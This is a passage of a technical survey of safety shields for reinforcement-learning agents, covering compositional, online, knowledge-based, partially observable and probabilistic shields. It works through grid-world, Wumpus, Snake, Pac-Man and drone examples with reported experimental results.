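A builder can also make a separate shield for each of the other movers. In the 10×10 grid, three shields that each cover the agent and one other mover need 30,000 joint positions in total, instead of 100 million. The agent may then take any action that all three shields allow, but there may be no such action, even if each shield is correct for its own mover. In a corridor, for example, a pursuer to the west may leave only "east" safe, while a pursuer to the east leaves only "west".

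If agents control several of the figures, each agent's shield can depend on what the other shields guarantee. Brorholt and colleagues gave each car in a line a shield based only on that car's speed, the speed of the car in front and the distance between them. At first no such shield existed for cars in the middle of the line, because a car cannot stop the one behind from hitting it. They solved this by computing each shield on the assumption that the car behind would never crash into the car in front, which the rear car's own shield guaranteed. For the reduced problem, the computation took 3 seconds instead of 78 minutes. With the full 200 metres it took 6.5 seconds, and the shield could be reused throughout a line of ten cars.

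This method is somewhat less permissive, because separate shields may forbid actions that would be safe if the cars coordinated. The builder must also find suitable assumptions, which Brorholt and colleagues call "an art", and arrange them to avoid circular dependencies between shields.

### Checking the near future while the agent runs

Another approach is to analyse only the states that the agent could reach soon, while it is running. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on a two-player version of *Snake* where snakes choose a direction only at crossings. When the agent's snake enters a corridor, the shield begins to analyse the choices at the next crossing. It considers every route the other snake could take in the meantime and looks a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, beyond the crossing. For each choice, it computes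 the lowest collision probability the agent could still achieve, and it blocks the choices that are too risky. If the other snake picks a direction before the agent arrives, the shield can repeat the analysis with fewer possibilities.

The computation time grew exponentially with the horizon. Up to 17 steps, every analysis took less than a second. At 20 steps, the average was below a second, but the slowest took about 3 seconds. Near 30 steps, the average was more than 10 seconds and the slowest took minutes. The length of the snakes had little effect on computation time, although the number of possible game positions grows exponentially with it. Könighofer and colleagues cite an earlier shield for a similar game, which took about 6 hours to compute in advance with a horizon of 10.

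Online shielding gives up the guarantee that an answer will arrive in time, because the computation time has no upper limit. If the agent reaches the crossing before the answer is ready, it has to wait, and waiting must itself be safe. Online shielding also gives up the guarantee of lasting safety, because the agent may enter a trap whose end lies beyond the horizon. In the row of cells, a shield that looks two steps ahead from B checks only C and D, which are both dry, and allows "east". It needs a horizon of three to find the lava, and a horizon of n + 1 for a belt of n cells.

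In a game without probabilities, if the backward computation marks new states for only k rounds, a horizon of k + 1 is always enough. But finding k normally requires the full computation that online shielding is meant to avoid. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a horizon longer than the distance between neighbouring crossings. This rule of thumb does not guarantee safety, though with a horizon of 15 their first shielded agent lost no training game through a collision.

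How far ahead a shield needs to look depends on the hazard. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) wrote 43 safety properties for video games and built a shield that tries out possible futures by running the game's emulator. Looking three steps ahead was enough to fix all the violated properties that they considered simple. In *Assault*, for example, a gun overheats if the player fires too often, and the player can prevent this at the last moment by not firing. In *Bowling*, by contrast, a bad throw comes hundreds of frames before the ball misses all the pins, so a shield with a short horizon would find the problem only after the ball had left the player's hand.

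A limited look-ahead can still guarantee lasting safety if it has to end in a state where the agent can remain safe for ever. Model predictive shielding, which Könighofer and colleagues describe, allows an action only if a backup policy could then bring the agent to such a state within k steps. In the row of cells, this blocks "east" in B for every value of k, because no policy leads from C back to safety. The method also blocks safe actions if the backup policy would need more than k steps to reach safety, or if only a different policy would get there.

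## Checking actions against a knowledge base when hazards are hidden

A shield needs the agent's state and the positions of the hazards to compute a winning region. If the agent cannot see the hazards, the shield has to infer their positions from indirect evidence. The textbook example is the Wumpus World, a grid with a man-eating monster, the wumpus, which the agent cannot see but can smell from neighbouring cells. The example comes from a computer game that Gregory Yob wrote in the early 1970s, and Roch uses it in the lecture slides *Logical Agents* to introduce propositional reasoning.

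*A Simple Integration of Epistemic Logic and Reinforcement Learning* (Engesser, Le Marre and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield for a simplified version of the Wumpus world. The agent starts in the bottom left corner of a square grid and has to reach the top right. At each step it moves up, down, left or right, or stays where it is. It knows how many wumpuses there are but not where, and it dies if it enters a cell that holds one. The shield allows a move only if the agent's knowledge base entails that the target cell is free of wumpuses.

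This one-step check is enough here because the wumpuses never move, the agent's moves never slip, and the agent can always stay where it is.

### Explicit and implicit beliefs

The knowledge base has two parts. The first holds the agent's explicit beliefs, which are the sentences it has stored: its own position and, for every cell it has visited, "there is a smell here" or "there is no smell here". The second part, the common ground, contains general rules about the grid that the designer supplies. The agent's implicit beliefs are all the sentences that the two parts together entail. Engesser and colleagues write △p for "the agent explicitly believes p" and □p for "the agent implicitly believes p". Their shield for the move "up" is then a formula that covers every cell (x, y), where x is the column and y the row:

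△(the agent is at (x, y)) → □(no wumpus at (x, y + 1)).

The agent never stores the sentence "there is no wumpus at (2,2)". It has to derive it from the smells, using rules such as these:

1. Exactly k cells hold a wumpus.
2. A cell smells if and only if at least one neighbouring cell holds a wumpus. Diagonal cells are not neighbours.
3. The start and the goal hold no wumpus.

Engesser and colleagues print a weaker list. It gives the second rule in one direction only, stating that cells next to a wumpus smell and, equivalently, that cells without a smell are not next to a wumpus. Under that list, a smell would never help to locate a wumpus. The third rule appears in their description of the starting states but not in the common ground. Without it, an agent that left the start and met a smell in the next cell could not prove that the start was free, so the shield would block it from going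 back. Their program may well contain both rules, but a shield built from the printed list would be needlessly restrictive.

### Turning the question over to a SAT solver

To test whether the knowledge base entails a sentence, software gives the knowledge base and the negation of the sentence to a SAT solver, a program that searches for an assignment of true and false that satisfies a formula. If no assignment satisfies both, the knowledge base entails the sentence. Engesser and colleagues express the same test by asking whether the formula "(explicit beliefs and common ground) → no wumpus in the target cell" is valid, meaning true under every assignment.

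For example, let W₂₂ stand for "cell (2,2) holds a wumpus" and S₁₂ for "cell (1,2) smells". In a 3×3 grid, the second rule gives

S₁₂ ↔ (W₁₁ ∨ W₁₃ ∨ W₂₂).

Suppose the agent has visited (1,2) and smelled nothing, so the knowledge base contains ¬S₁₂. To find out whether (2,2) is free, the software adds W₂₂. The rule then makes S₁₂ true, which contradicts ¬S₁₂. No assignment satisfies all the sentences, so the knowledge base entails ¬W₂₂ and the shield allows the agent to enter.

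In a small grid, a program could list every possible arrangement of wumpuses. Two wumpuses in a 7×7 grid have 1,081 possible arrangements, but ten in a 10×10 grid have about 14 trillion, too many to list at every step. A SAT solver can often avoid listing them by ruling out many arrangements at once, although in the worst case its running time still grows exponentially with the number of propositional letters.

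Engesser and colleagues prove that evaluating the formulas of their language is complete for the complexity class Θ₂ᴾ, which means that it is in the class and no problem in the class is harder. Θ₂ᴾ contains the problems a computer could solve in polynomial time by sending polynomially many queries to a SAT solver that returns each result instantly, where no query depends on the result of another. In practice, a program can therefore send all its queries to SAT solvers in parallel. To reach this result, they had to rule out implicit beliefs about implicit beliefs. Without that restriction, the problem is complete for PSPACE, which contains Θ₂ᴾ. The Wumpus shield uses only a small part of the language and needs a single query per move.

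### A grid of nine cells

Take a 3×3 grid with the start at (1,1), the goal at (3,3) and one wumpus. Each observation shortens the list of places where the wumpus could be:

| Observation | Possible positions of the wumpus |
|---|---|
| none yet | (2,1), (3,1), (1,2), (2,2), (3,2), (1,3), (2,3) |
| no smell at (1,1) | (3,1), (2,2), (3,2), (1,3), (2,3) |
| smell at (2,1) | (3,1), (2,2) |
| no smell at (1,2) | (3,1) |

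At the start, the agent smells nothing, so both neighbouring cells are free. It moves to (2,1) and notices a smell. The wumpus must be at (3,1) or (2,2), and the shield blocks both moves because neither cell is provably free. The agent can only stay or go back. It returns through the start to (1,2), where it smells nothing. The wumpus therefore can't be at (2,2), so the shield lets the agent move there and continue through (2,3) to the goal.

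Suppose (2,1) and (1,2) both smell. If there is only one wumpus, it must be in (2,2), the only cell next to both that could hold it. All the other cells are then provably free, and the agent can walk around the edge.

With two wumpuses, the same smells leave five possible arrangements:

- (2,2) and (3,1)
- (2,2) and (1,3)
- (2,2) and (3,2)
- (2,2) and (2,3)
- (3,1) and (1,3)

The agent could move next into (3,1), (2,2) or (1,3), but each of these cells holds a wumpus in at least one of the five arrangements. The shield therefore blocks all three, and the agent can only move between the three cells it already knows. It is stuck because, although each arrangement has a safe route to the goal, no single route is safe in all five.

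### Known to be safe, or not known to be dangerous

A shield could use a more lenient standard and block a move only if the knowledge base entails that the target cell holds a wumpus. The two standards differ when the knowledge base settles the question neither way:

| What the knowledge base entails | Allow only what is known to be safe | Block only what is known to be unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| the cell is free | allow | allow |
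| the cell holds a wumpus | block | block |
| neither | block | allow |

In the last example, the lenient shield would block nothing. If the five arrangements are equally likely, an agent has a four in five chance of dying if it enters (2,2) and a two in five chance if it enters (3,1).

The strict standard is common in planning, where a program works out a sequence of actions from a description of the world. *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (Brafman and Shani, 2014) uses a 4×4 Wumpus grid in which an agent may enter a cell only if that cell is safe in every state the agent considers possible. The planner tracks whether the agent knows each statement to be true, knows it to be false, or knows neither. *Reinforcement Learning with External Knowledge by using Logical Neural Networks* (2021) is closer to the lenient standard. Its shield computes how strongly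 the chosen action contradicts a set of logical rules and uses the result to filter out unsafe or useless actions, so an action that no rule mentions contradicts none of them.

Missing rules also affect the two standards differently. In propositional logic, adding a sentence to a knowledge base never removes anything it already entails, so leaving out a true rule can only reduce what can be proved. A strict shield then blocks more moves than necessary, while a lenient shield may let the agent walk into a hazard that the missing rule would have revealed. This is the main reason to prefer the strict standard when the rules may be incomplete and a single accident is unacceptable.

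An agent that enters only cells known to be safe sometimes gets stuck, and better reasoning cannot always help. *Causal Belief Decomposition for Planning with Sensing* (2019) describes an agent for larger Wumpus grids with pits. The agent always headed for the nearest cell that might contain the gold, moving only through cells known to be safe. It failed on some grids, and for every failure a SAT solver proved from the information the agent had gathered that the grid was unsolvable.

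### Two wumpuses in a 7×7 grid

Engesser and colleagues tested their shield with Q-learning agents in a 7×7 grid with two wumpuses. Each agent learned a value for every pair of belief base and move. They compared four variants: a plain agent, one with a shield, one with an extra reward of 0.01 for each new cell in which it noticed a smell, and one with both. The extra reward was meant to encourage agents to move around and look for a way past the wumpus. They ran each variant ten times, for 30,000 episodes of up to 100 steps, and regularly tested the learned policies on 100 separate starting states.

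The shielded agents never ran into a wumpus. All four variants learned to reach the goal in most cases, and the shielded agents had the best score, defined as the success rate minus the death rate. However, they needed more steps, since they had to avoid every cell they could not prove free. The extra reward alone also raised the success rate and lowered the death rate, but by less than the shield did. Combining the two gave slightly shorter routes and a slightly lower score than the shield alone.

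The absence of deaths was expected, because the simulated wumpuses obeyed the rules in the knowledge base. It was less certain that such a cautious shield would improve the overall score, but it did, even though it makes success impossible in some grids. In 91 of the 1,081 arrangements, a wumpus is next to the start. The agent then notices a smell before its first move, cannot prove that either neighbouring cell is free, and has to stay where it is for the whole episode. Requiring proof therefore caps the success rate at about 92%, and the real limit is lower because agents can also get stuck later. The wumpuses actually block every path to the goal in only two arrangements, those in which they occupy both cells next to the start or both cells next to the goal.

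### False, outdated and contradictory beliefs

Roch separates two requirements for a logical agent. Its reasoning must be sound, meaning that it derives only what the knowledge base entails, and the knowledge base must be grounded, meaning that its sentences match the real world. A SAT solver satisfies only the first requirement.

Suppose the common ground for the 3×3 grid contains "exactly one wumpus", but there are two, at (3,1) and (1,3). The agent smells nothing at (1,1) and detects smells at (2,1) and (1,2). These correct observations and the false rule together imply that the wumpus is at (2,2) and that (3,1) and (1,3) are free. The shield therefore blocks the only safe way forward and allows the two moves that kill the agent. Without any rule about the number of wumpuses, it would have blocked all three moves, so a false rule is more dangerous to a strict shield than a missing one.

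Beliefs can also start out true and become false later. The agents of Engesser and colleagues keep every belief about a smell forever, which is correct as long as the wumpuses don't move. If a wumpus could move, an agent would still treat "no smell at (1,2)" as proof that (2,2) is free after the wumpus had arrived there. Roch addresses this by attaching a time to each observation, so the knowledge base contains "no smell at (1,2) at time 3", which proves only that (2,2) was free at time 3. To conclude anything about time 10, the agent needs rules about how the wumpus moves.

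Without time stamps, the agent might return to (1,2), notice a smell, and store this alongside its earlier belief that there is none. The knowledge base would then contradict itself. Since no assignment makes it true, it would entail every sentence, including "no wumpus" for every cell, and a strict shield would allow every move. A lenient shield would block every move for the same reason. Engesser and colleagues mention that actions can produce inconsistent beliefs and leave it to the modeller to prevent this. A simple safeguard is to use the SAT solver to check first whether the knowledge base alone is satisfiable, and to let the agent move only if it is.

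A faulty sensor has similar effects. If the agent's smell sensor misses a stench once, a false sentence enters the knowledge base, and the shield may treat the wumpus's cell as proven safe. When sensors have known error rates, the knowledge base needs to store degrees of belief instead of facts.

### Shields over the set of possible states

If hazards move or the agent can slip, the shield may have to look ahead with incomplete information. Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023) do this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent receives observations instead of seeing the state.

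Their shield keeps track of the belief support, the set of all states the agent might currently be in. After each action a and observation z, it replaces the old set B with a new one:

B′ = {s′ : a can lead from some state in B to s′, and the agent can observe z in s′}.

In the 3×3 grid with two wumpuses, the belief support is the set of five possible arrangements, each paired with the agent's position. It contains the same information as the knowledge base, but as a list of situations instead of sentences.

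When the agent only has to avoid unsafe states, the backward computation works as before, except that it marks sets of states, starting with every set that contains an unsafe one.

The shield must check the set of states the agent could be in as a whole, because a set can be dangerous even when each state in it is safe on its own. Suppose cells X and Y look alike, and in both the agent must move east or west. Lava lies to the east of X and to the west of Y. An agent that knows which cell it is in has a safe move, but one that could be in either does not, so the set {X, Y} is dangerous. The shield must also block any earlier action that could leave the agent unsure which of the two cells it is in.

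#### The cost of the computation

The shields come from a method in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020). A guarantee of complete safety depends only on which states are possible, not on how likely each one is, so the method can use sets of possible states instead of infinitely many probability distributions. The number of sets is finite but can grow exponentially with the number of states, and the underlying problem is complete for EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. To avoid building the whole collection of sets, the method uses a SAT solver to search for simple policies that lead safely to sets already known to be winning. It then adds the sets from which such a policy succeeds to the winning region. If the search stops early, this region may be smaller than the largest possible one, which leaves the shield safe but less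 permissive.

The computation required still rises steeply. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) measures this in a maze where the agent observes only whether it is standing on a trap or the exit. The paper also tests dividing the maze into parts and computing a shield for each. If the agent could be in more than one part, it may take only actions that the shields for all those parts allow.

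| Maze | States | One shield | Separate shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 | 37 | 1 second | 2 seconds |
| 10×10 | 101 | 598 seconds | 55 seconds |
| 16×16 | 257 | 6,314 seconds | 1,504 seconds |
| 20×20 | 401 | timed out | 1,605 seconds |

With a single shield, the number of states grew about sevenfold between the first and third rows, while the time grew more than 6,000-fold.

#### Reaching the goal as well as avoiding harm

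Carr and colleagues (2023) require the agent to avoid unsafe states and reach the goal with probability 1. A set of possible states counts as winning only if some policy achieves both, so the shield keeps the agent out of dead ends as well as traps. The shield does not choose a route, but the agent will eventually reach the goal if it keeps trying every allowed action in situations that recur, though there is no limit on how long this may take. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) applies the same kind of winning region to a planner that works out its actions while it runs.

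Some problems have no such shield. In the Wumpus experiment, two of the 1,081 arrangements have no route to the goal, so no policy can guarantee reaching it, and the starting set is not winning in this sense. A shield that only avoids hazards exists, but it may leave the agent stuck.

The shield's model does not need correct probabilities, but it must contain the right transitions. If the shield only has to avoid hazards, the model can be conservative, meaning that it must include every transition that can happen but may also include extra ones. One sentence in the paper reverses this condition, though the formal definition is correct. Someone who built a model from that sentence could leave out a slip into the lava. To guarantee that the agent reaches the goal, the model must have exactly the same transitions as the environment, because an extra one might add a route to the goal that the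 environment does not have.

#### Six grids with limited sight

Carr and colleagues tested their shields in six grid worlds. In one, a rover with noisy readings of its position and fuel level must reach the opposite corner without running out of fuel. In another, the agent must escape from a faster robot. It can see only nearby cells, but it can scan the whole grid instead of moving. According to the 2022 version of the paper, the models had 37 to 5,976 states, and the shields took 2 to 167 seconds to compute.

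They trained agents with REINFORCE, a standard learning algorithm, for 5,000 episodes. Some agents kept the shield throughout, while others lost it after 1,000 episodes, either at once or gradually. Each episode could contain at most one violation, and the figures are averages over the six grids:

| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
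| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Unshielded agents violated the rule in about 63% of training episodes. Shielded agents never did, as the theory predicts when the model matches the environment. Agents that lost the shield all at once violated the rule in almost half of the remaining 4,000 episodes, so they had apparently learned little caution from it. Agents that lost it gradually committed far fewer violations. During learning, this was partly because the shield was still acting some of the time, but they also committed few violations after learning. Because that number was not zero, an agent that must never violate the rule has to keep its shield.

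The shield often helped the agents learn, because it kept accidents from ending episodes early. In the maze of traps, an agent moving at random without the shield crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield, it could not crash, and it reached the exit after about 47 steps. The benefit was small in the escape from the faster robot. There, a random agent reached the door in about 1% of episodes without the shield and 8% with it, and training with the shield brought only a slight improvement. Many of the actions the shield blocked would very rarely have led to a collision.

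This grid also shows how gathering information can help an agent whose moves are restricted. At one point in a run, the robot could have been in so many places that the shield blocked moves to the south and east. The agent then scanned the grid, which reduced the number of possible states. In the Wumpus World, however, an agent can learn more only by entering new cells, which a strict shield may forbid.

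### An earlier rule-based supervisor for Pac-Man

*A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) predates both of these shields and uses a knowledge base to enforce rules of conduct on a trained agent. The agent plays the video game *Pac-Man*, in which the player collects food in a maze and must avoid ghosts. After eating a "power pellet", the player can eat the ghosts for extra points, but the paper adds a rule that forbids this. The ghosts are visible, so the difficulty is recognising which moves break the rule.

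Their supervisor receives the list of possible moves, removes those it can prove forbidden, and passes the rest to the policy, which makes it a pre-shield with the lenient standard. Its rules specify which moves violate the prohibition. For example, moving north counts as eating a ghost if a frightened ghost is in the cell to the north, or is right next to that cell and could step into it. The rules are written in defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligations and prohibitions in which stronger rules can override weaker ones, and a theorem prover derives the conclusions. If every move is forbidden, the supervisor picks the one it ranks as least bad.

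An agent that had learned to hunt ghosts ate an average of 1.7 per game without the supervisor and none in 100 games with it. Its win rate rose from 87% to 92%, but its average score fell from 1,503.5 to 1,211.67 because it no longer earned points for ghosts.

Under a second version of the rule, which protected only the blue ghost, the agent still ate an average of 0.01 blue ghosts per game. The supervisor's logs showed two causes. Sometimes Pac-Man was trapped in a corner with no permitted move. In other cases, it reached a power pellet and the blue ghost in the same step. The ghost was not frightened before that step, so the rule did not apply and the supervisor allowed the move. The supervisor had no rule stating that eating the pellet would frighten the ghost immediately.

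Instead of adding that rule, Neufeld and colleagues identified four places in the maze where such violations could occur and told Pac-Man to keep away from them when a ghost was near. Because the rules were separate from the policy, they did not have to retrain the agent. In the next 100 games, Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts, but its win rate was 87% instead of 94%. The test was too short to show that the repair worked, because an agent that still ate a blue ghost in one game out of a hundred would have a 37% chance of eating none in 100 games.

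*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) later used the supervisor in training the agent, on a 5×3 grid with one ghost. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) refined these training methods. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) rebuilt the supervisor with a different reasoning program and added a rule against stopping where a ghost could walk into Pac-Man. Its evaluation covered 1,000 games, a more suitable number for violations this rare.

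## Setting a risk limit when moves can go wrong

A worst-case shield blocks every action that could lead to a hazard, however small the chance, so on slippery ground it may block almost every action.

Suppose a grid has a row of dry floor in the north, a row of ice in the middle and a row of lava in the south. On the dry floor, every move succeeds, and the agent can also stay in place. On the ice, every action, including "stay", slides the agent into the lava with probability 0.1 and otherwise has its intended effect. One icy cell holds a key, which the agent picks up by entering the cell. The backward computation for a worst-case shield marks all the icy cells as unsafe in its first round, because every action there could end in lava. The shield then blocks every step onto the ice, so the agent never gets the key. If the whole floor were icy, the winning region would be empty.

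Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, measured this effect in a 5×3 corridor with slippery cells and a pit. An agent that ignored safety fell into the pit with probability 12.5%. A worst-case shield reduced that probability to zero, but it allowed only 2% of the actions the agent chose. In two larger grids with a delivery drone, it allowed 21% and 16% of the actions that similar agents chose.

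A probabilistic shield calculates how likely each action is to lead to an accident and blocks only the actions whose risk exceeds a limit. Könighofer and colleagues (2025) justify this approach with the example of sensors and motors that occasionally fail. A model that leaves out these failures is too optimistic, but a shield designed for failure at every step is too cautious to be useful.

### The risk of an action

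The risk of an action is the probability of reaching an unsafe state after taking it, if every later choice is as safe as possible. The shield usually counts only accidents within a horizon of h steps. Let xₖ(s) be the lowest probability, over all policies, of reaching an unsafe state within k steps from state s. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of action a in state s as

riskₕ(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · xₕ₋₁(s′),

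where the sum covers every possible next state s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of arriving there. The values of x come from the same formula:

- If s is unsafe, xₖ(s) = 1 for every k.
- If s is not unsafe, x₀(s) = 0, because no steps remain in which anything could happen.
- Otherwise, xₖ(s) is the smallest value of riskₖ(s, a) over all the actions a available in s.

A program starts with x₀ and uses each round's results to calculate the next. In the icy grid, x₁ is 0 on the dry floor and 0.1 on the ice. For an agent on the ice with two steps to go, "north" leads to the dry floor unless the agent slips, so its risk is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. "East" leads to another icy cell, where the next move also has a risk of 0.1, so its total risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. If an agent on the dry floor moves south, it reaches the ice safely but may slip on its next move, so the risk of going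 south is 1 × 0.1 = 0.1.

The shield compares these risks with its action limit ε and allows every action whose risk is at most ε:

| Agent's cell and action | Risk | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dry floor, "stay" | 0 | allow | allow |
| dry floor, "south" onto the ice | 0.1 | block | allow |
| ice, "north" to the dry floor | 0.1 | block | allow |
| ice, "east" to more ice | 0.19 | block | block |

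With a limit of 0.15, the agent can fetch the key by walking along the dry floor, stepping down onto the right cell and coming straight back, but it cannot walk along the ice. With a limit of 0.05, it has to stay off the ice, as it does under the worst-case shield. If it started on the ice, no action would meet the limit, and the shield would need a separate rule for choosing one.

An agent can also get into this position through an action that the shield allowed. Suppose one dry cell is slightly sloped, so that a move along it ends on the ice with probability 0.04. The risk of that move is 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.004, which is below the limit of 0.05, so the shield allows it. But if the agent does land on the ice, every action there exceeds the limit. This cannot happen with a worst-case shield, because no action it allows can take the agent out of the winning region.

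The assumption about later choices is optimistic, since a learning agent may choose badly. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, consider the opposite, that all later choices are as dangerous as possible. They warn that a limit on the risk calculated this way may be too restrictive and may leave the agent with no allowed action. In the icy grid, an agent on the dry floor could later walk onto the ice and stay there until it fell in. Without a step limit, its worst-case probability of falling in is 1, so even "stay" on the dry floor would fail every limit below 1. The optimistic assumption avoids this problem, but the limit then applies to each action separately, and an agent that keeps taking allowed risks can exceed it over a whole run.

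According to Könighofer and colleagues (2025), the computation time grows linearly with the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon. When a program can only approximate the risks, it should return upper bounds, because a shield that underestimates a risk may allow an action above the limit. This matters particularly when there is no horizon, because the program has to stop after some number of rounds and the values of xₖ approach the true risk from below. Pranger and Könighofer's software therefore uses, by default, methods that account for this error.

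### Absolute and relative limits

The limit in the table is absolute, meaning that the same number applies in every state. Jansen and colleagues use a relative limit, which first appeared in a 2018 preprint of their work. Their shield compares each action with the safest one available in the same state, and allows action a in state s if

δ · risk(s, a) ≤ the lowest risk of any action in s.

The number δ lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it allows every action. With δ = 0.5, it allows any action that is at most twice as risky as the safest one.

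Jansen and colleagues chose this rule because the safest action always passes, so the agent is never left without a move. Könighofer and colleagues give the same reason for using a relative limit in their online shield for *Snake*. The rule works as intended on the ice, where the lowest risk is 0.1. The shield allows "north" for every δ, and it allows "east" if δ × 0.19 ≤ 0.1, that is, if δ is at most about 0.53.

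On the dry floor, the lowest risk is 0, because the agent can stay where it is. Stepping onto the ice would require δ × 0.1 ≤ 0, which is false for every δ above 0. The relative rule therefore allows no risk wherever a risk-free action exists. The agent can never fetch the key, even if the probability of slipping is one in a million. In bad situations, however, the rule can be very lenient. If the safest action has a risk of 0.4, a shield with δ = 0.5 also allows an action with a risk of 0.8.

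Without a horizon, an action with a risk of 0 can lead only to states that also offer an action with a risk of 0. An agent that starts in such a state therefore stays among them, and the relative shield allows exactly the same actions as a worst-case shield. Heck and colleagues observed this in all four of their test models, three grids and a power-management problem, whatever value of δ they used. A finite horizon weakens the effect, because an action that carries no risk for the next ten steps may still lead to a state where an accident is possible in the eleventh.

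Heck and colleagues also tested an additive version, which limits the difference between an action's risk and the lowest risk instead of their ratio. It can allow some risk where a risk-free action exists, but they found it hard to tune. In the corridor, depending on the setting, it either allowed 2% of the safety-ignoring agent's choices, like the worst-case shield, or allowed 73.5% and left the probability of falling at 12.5%. A similar problem can arise in the icy grid, where the agent can fetch the key only if the permitted difference is at least 0.1. But "east" is only 0.09 riskier than "north", so any setting that lets the agent onto the ice also lets it walk along the ice.

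The introduction to Jansen and colleagues' paper describes their rule as a limit on the increase in risk, which would be the additive version. It also states that a higher δ makes the shield stricter, which is true only of the ratio version. A builder should follow the paper's formal definition.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* combines the two kinds of limit. It applies an absolute limit wherever at least one action meets it, and otherwise allows only actions whose risk is close to the lowest available. In the icy grid with an absolute limit of 0.15, this gives the same shield as in the table, because the relative limit would take effect only in cells more dangerous than the ice.

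### Why the horizon matters

Like the online shield described earlier, a probabilistic shield misses accidents that lie beyond its horizon. In the icy grid, the risks change with the horizon as follows:

| Agent's cell and action | h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dry floor, "south" onto the ice | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| ice, "north" to the dry floor | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| ice, "east" to more ice | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

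With a horizon of one step, moving onto the ice appears risk-free because the ice itself is not lava, so even a shield with a risk limit of 0 would allow it.

A short horizon can also leave out part of a risk. Suppose a one-way conveyor belt carries the agent for 30 moves, and on each move the agent falls into lava with probability 0.01. Stepping onto the belt has a risk of 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. A shield with a horizon of 10 includes only the step onto the belt and the first nine moves, so it calculates a risk of about 8.6%. If the limit is 10%, this shield allows the step, although the agent cannot turn back afterwards.

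Jansen and colleagues ran into the problem in *Pac-Man*, where they used a horizon of ten steps. They first estimated from observations how the ghosts move, and then calculated the risk of each of Pac-Man's moves. The results cover 300 training games for each maze:

| Maze | Ghosts | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17×6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
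| 17×10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27×25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

The shield raised the average score in every maze, including the largest, where it rose from −129 to 340. But with three or four ghosts, Pac-Man rarely or never finished the game. Jansen and colleagues explain that a shield with a ten-step horizon cannot stop the ghosts from surrounding Pac-Man before he can win.

The way they calculated risk may have contributed. To save time, they computed the risk from each ghost separately and then combined the results as if the ghosts were independent, so two ghosts with risks p and q give a combined risk of p + q − pq. But each separate calculation assumes that Pac-Man makes the best escape from that one ghost, and these escapes may be incompatible, as with the two pursuers in a corridor earlier. The combined risk may then be close to 0 even though Pac-Man is trapped.

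One drawback of a longer horizon is that it takes more computation, because the program can ignore only the ghosts that are too far away to reach Pac-Man within that horizon. Jansen and colleagues also tried computing risks only where they mattered most. In a simulated warehouse, where forklifts collect packages and can collide, they shielded only the crossings nearest the exit. The share of successful runs rose from 16% with no shielded crossings to 31% with two, 59% with four and 71% with eight. Shielding more crossings made little further difference.

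Errors in the model also add up over a longer horizon. Suppose the true probability of slipping is 0.02 on each step, but the builder estimated 0.01. Over one step, the calculated risk is too low by one percentage point. Over 20 slippery steps, the shield calculates a risk of about 18% that the agent slips at least once, when the true risk is about 33%.

Without a finite horizon, the risks may no longer distinguish good actions from bad ones. If every cell of a grid carries at least a 0.1% chance of an accident per step, an agent that keeps moving will eventually have one, so every action has a risk of 1. An absolute limit below 1 then blocks every action, while a relative limit allows them all because none is riskier than the safest one. With a horizon of 20 steps, the lowest risk is about 2%, and the shield can distinguish an ordinary cell from one where an accident is much more likely.

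This problem does not arise if the agent can always reach a place where it can stay without risk, such as the dry floor beside the ice. Pranger and Könighofer used risk limits of 0.01 and 0.001 with no horizon in their grid with slippery tiles beside lava.

### A drone in the wind

Könighofer and colleagues (2025) tested three absolute limits in a grid where a drone has to deliver a package without hitting a building. Each cell has its own wind direction, and on each move the wind has a 5% probability of pushing the drone that way. They trained one agent without a shield and three with pre-shields that had a horizon of 20 steps and limits of 0, 0.03 and 0.05.

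| Agent | Route it learned | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | the shortest and narrowest, with a relatively high risk of a crash | lower than with a limit of 0.03 or 0.05 |
| ε = 0.05 | between the buildings, slightly further from the walls | higher, and learned faster |
| ε = 0.03 | between the buildings, slightly further from the walls | higher, and learned faster |
| ε = 0 | the longest, all the way round a building | lower, because of the detour |

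The lower the limit, the fewer crashes the drone had during training. The limit of 0 gave the safest training, but the drone had to take a long detour. The other two limits ruled out the most dangerous routes and still left the drone a short one. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that this helped learning because the drone had fewer routes to explore but kept most of its freedom to choose among them.

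The 0.05 probability of a gust also explains why limits of 0.03 and 0.05 could lead to such similar routes. If a single gust can push the drone into a wall, the move has a risk of at least 0.05. A limit of 0.03 blocks every such move, while a limit of 0.05 allows one only if the drone faces no further risk within the horizon after surviving it. A crash that requires two gusts in a row has a probability of 0.05², or 0.0025, so either limit can allow moves that expose the drone to it. A limit of 0 blocks these moves too, which forces the drone to stay much further from the buildings.

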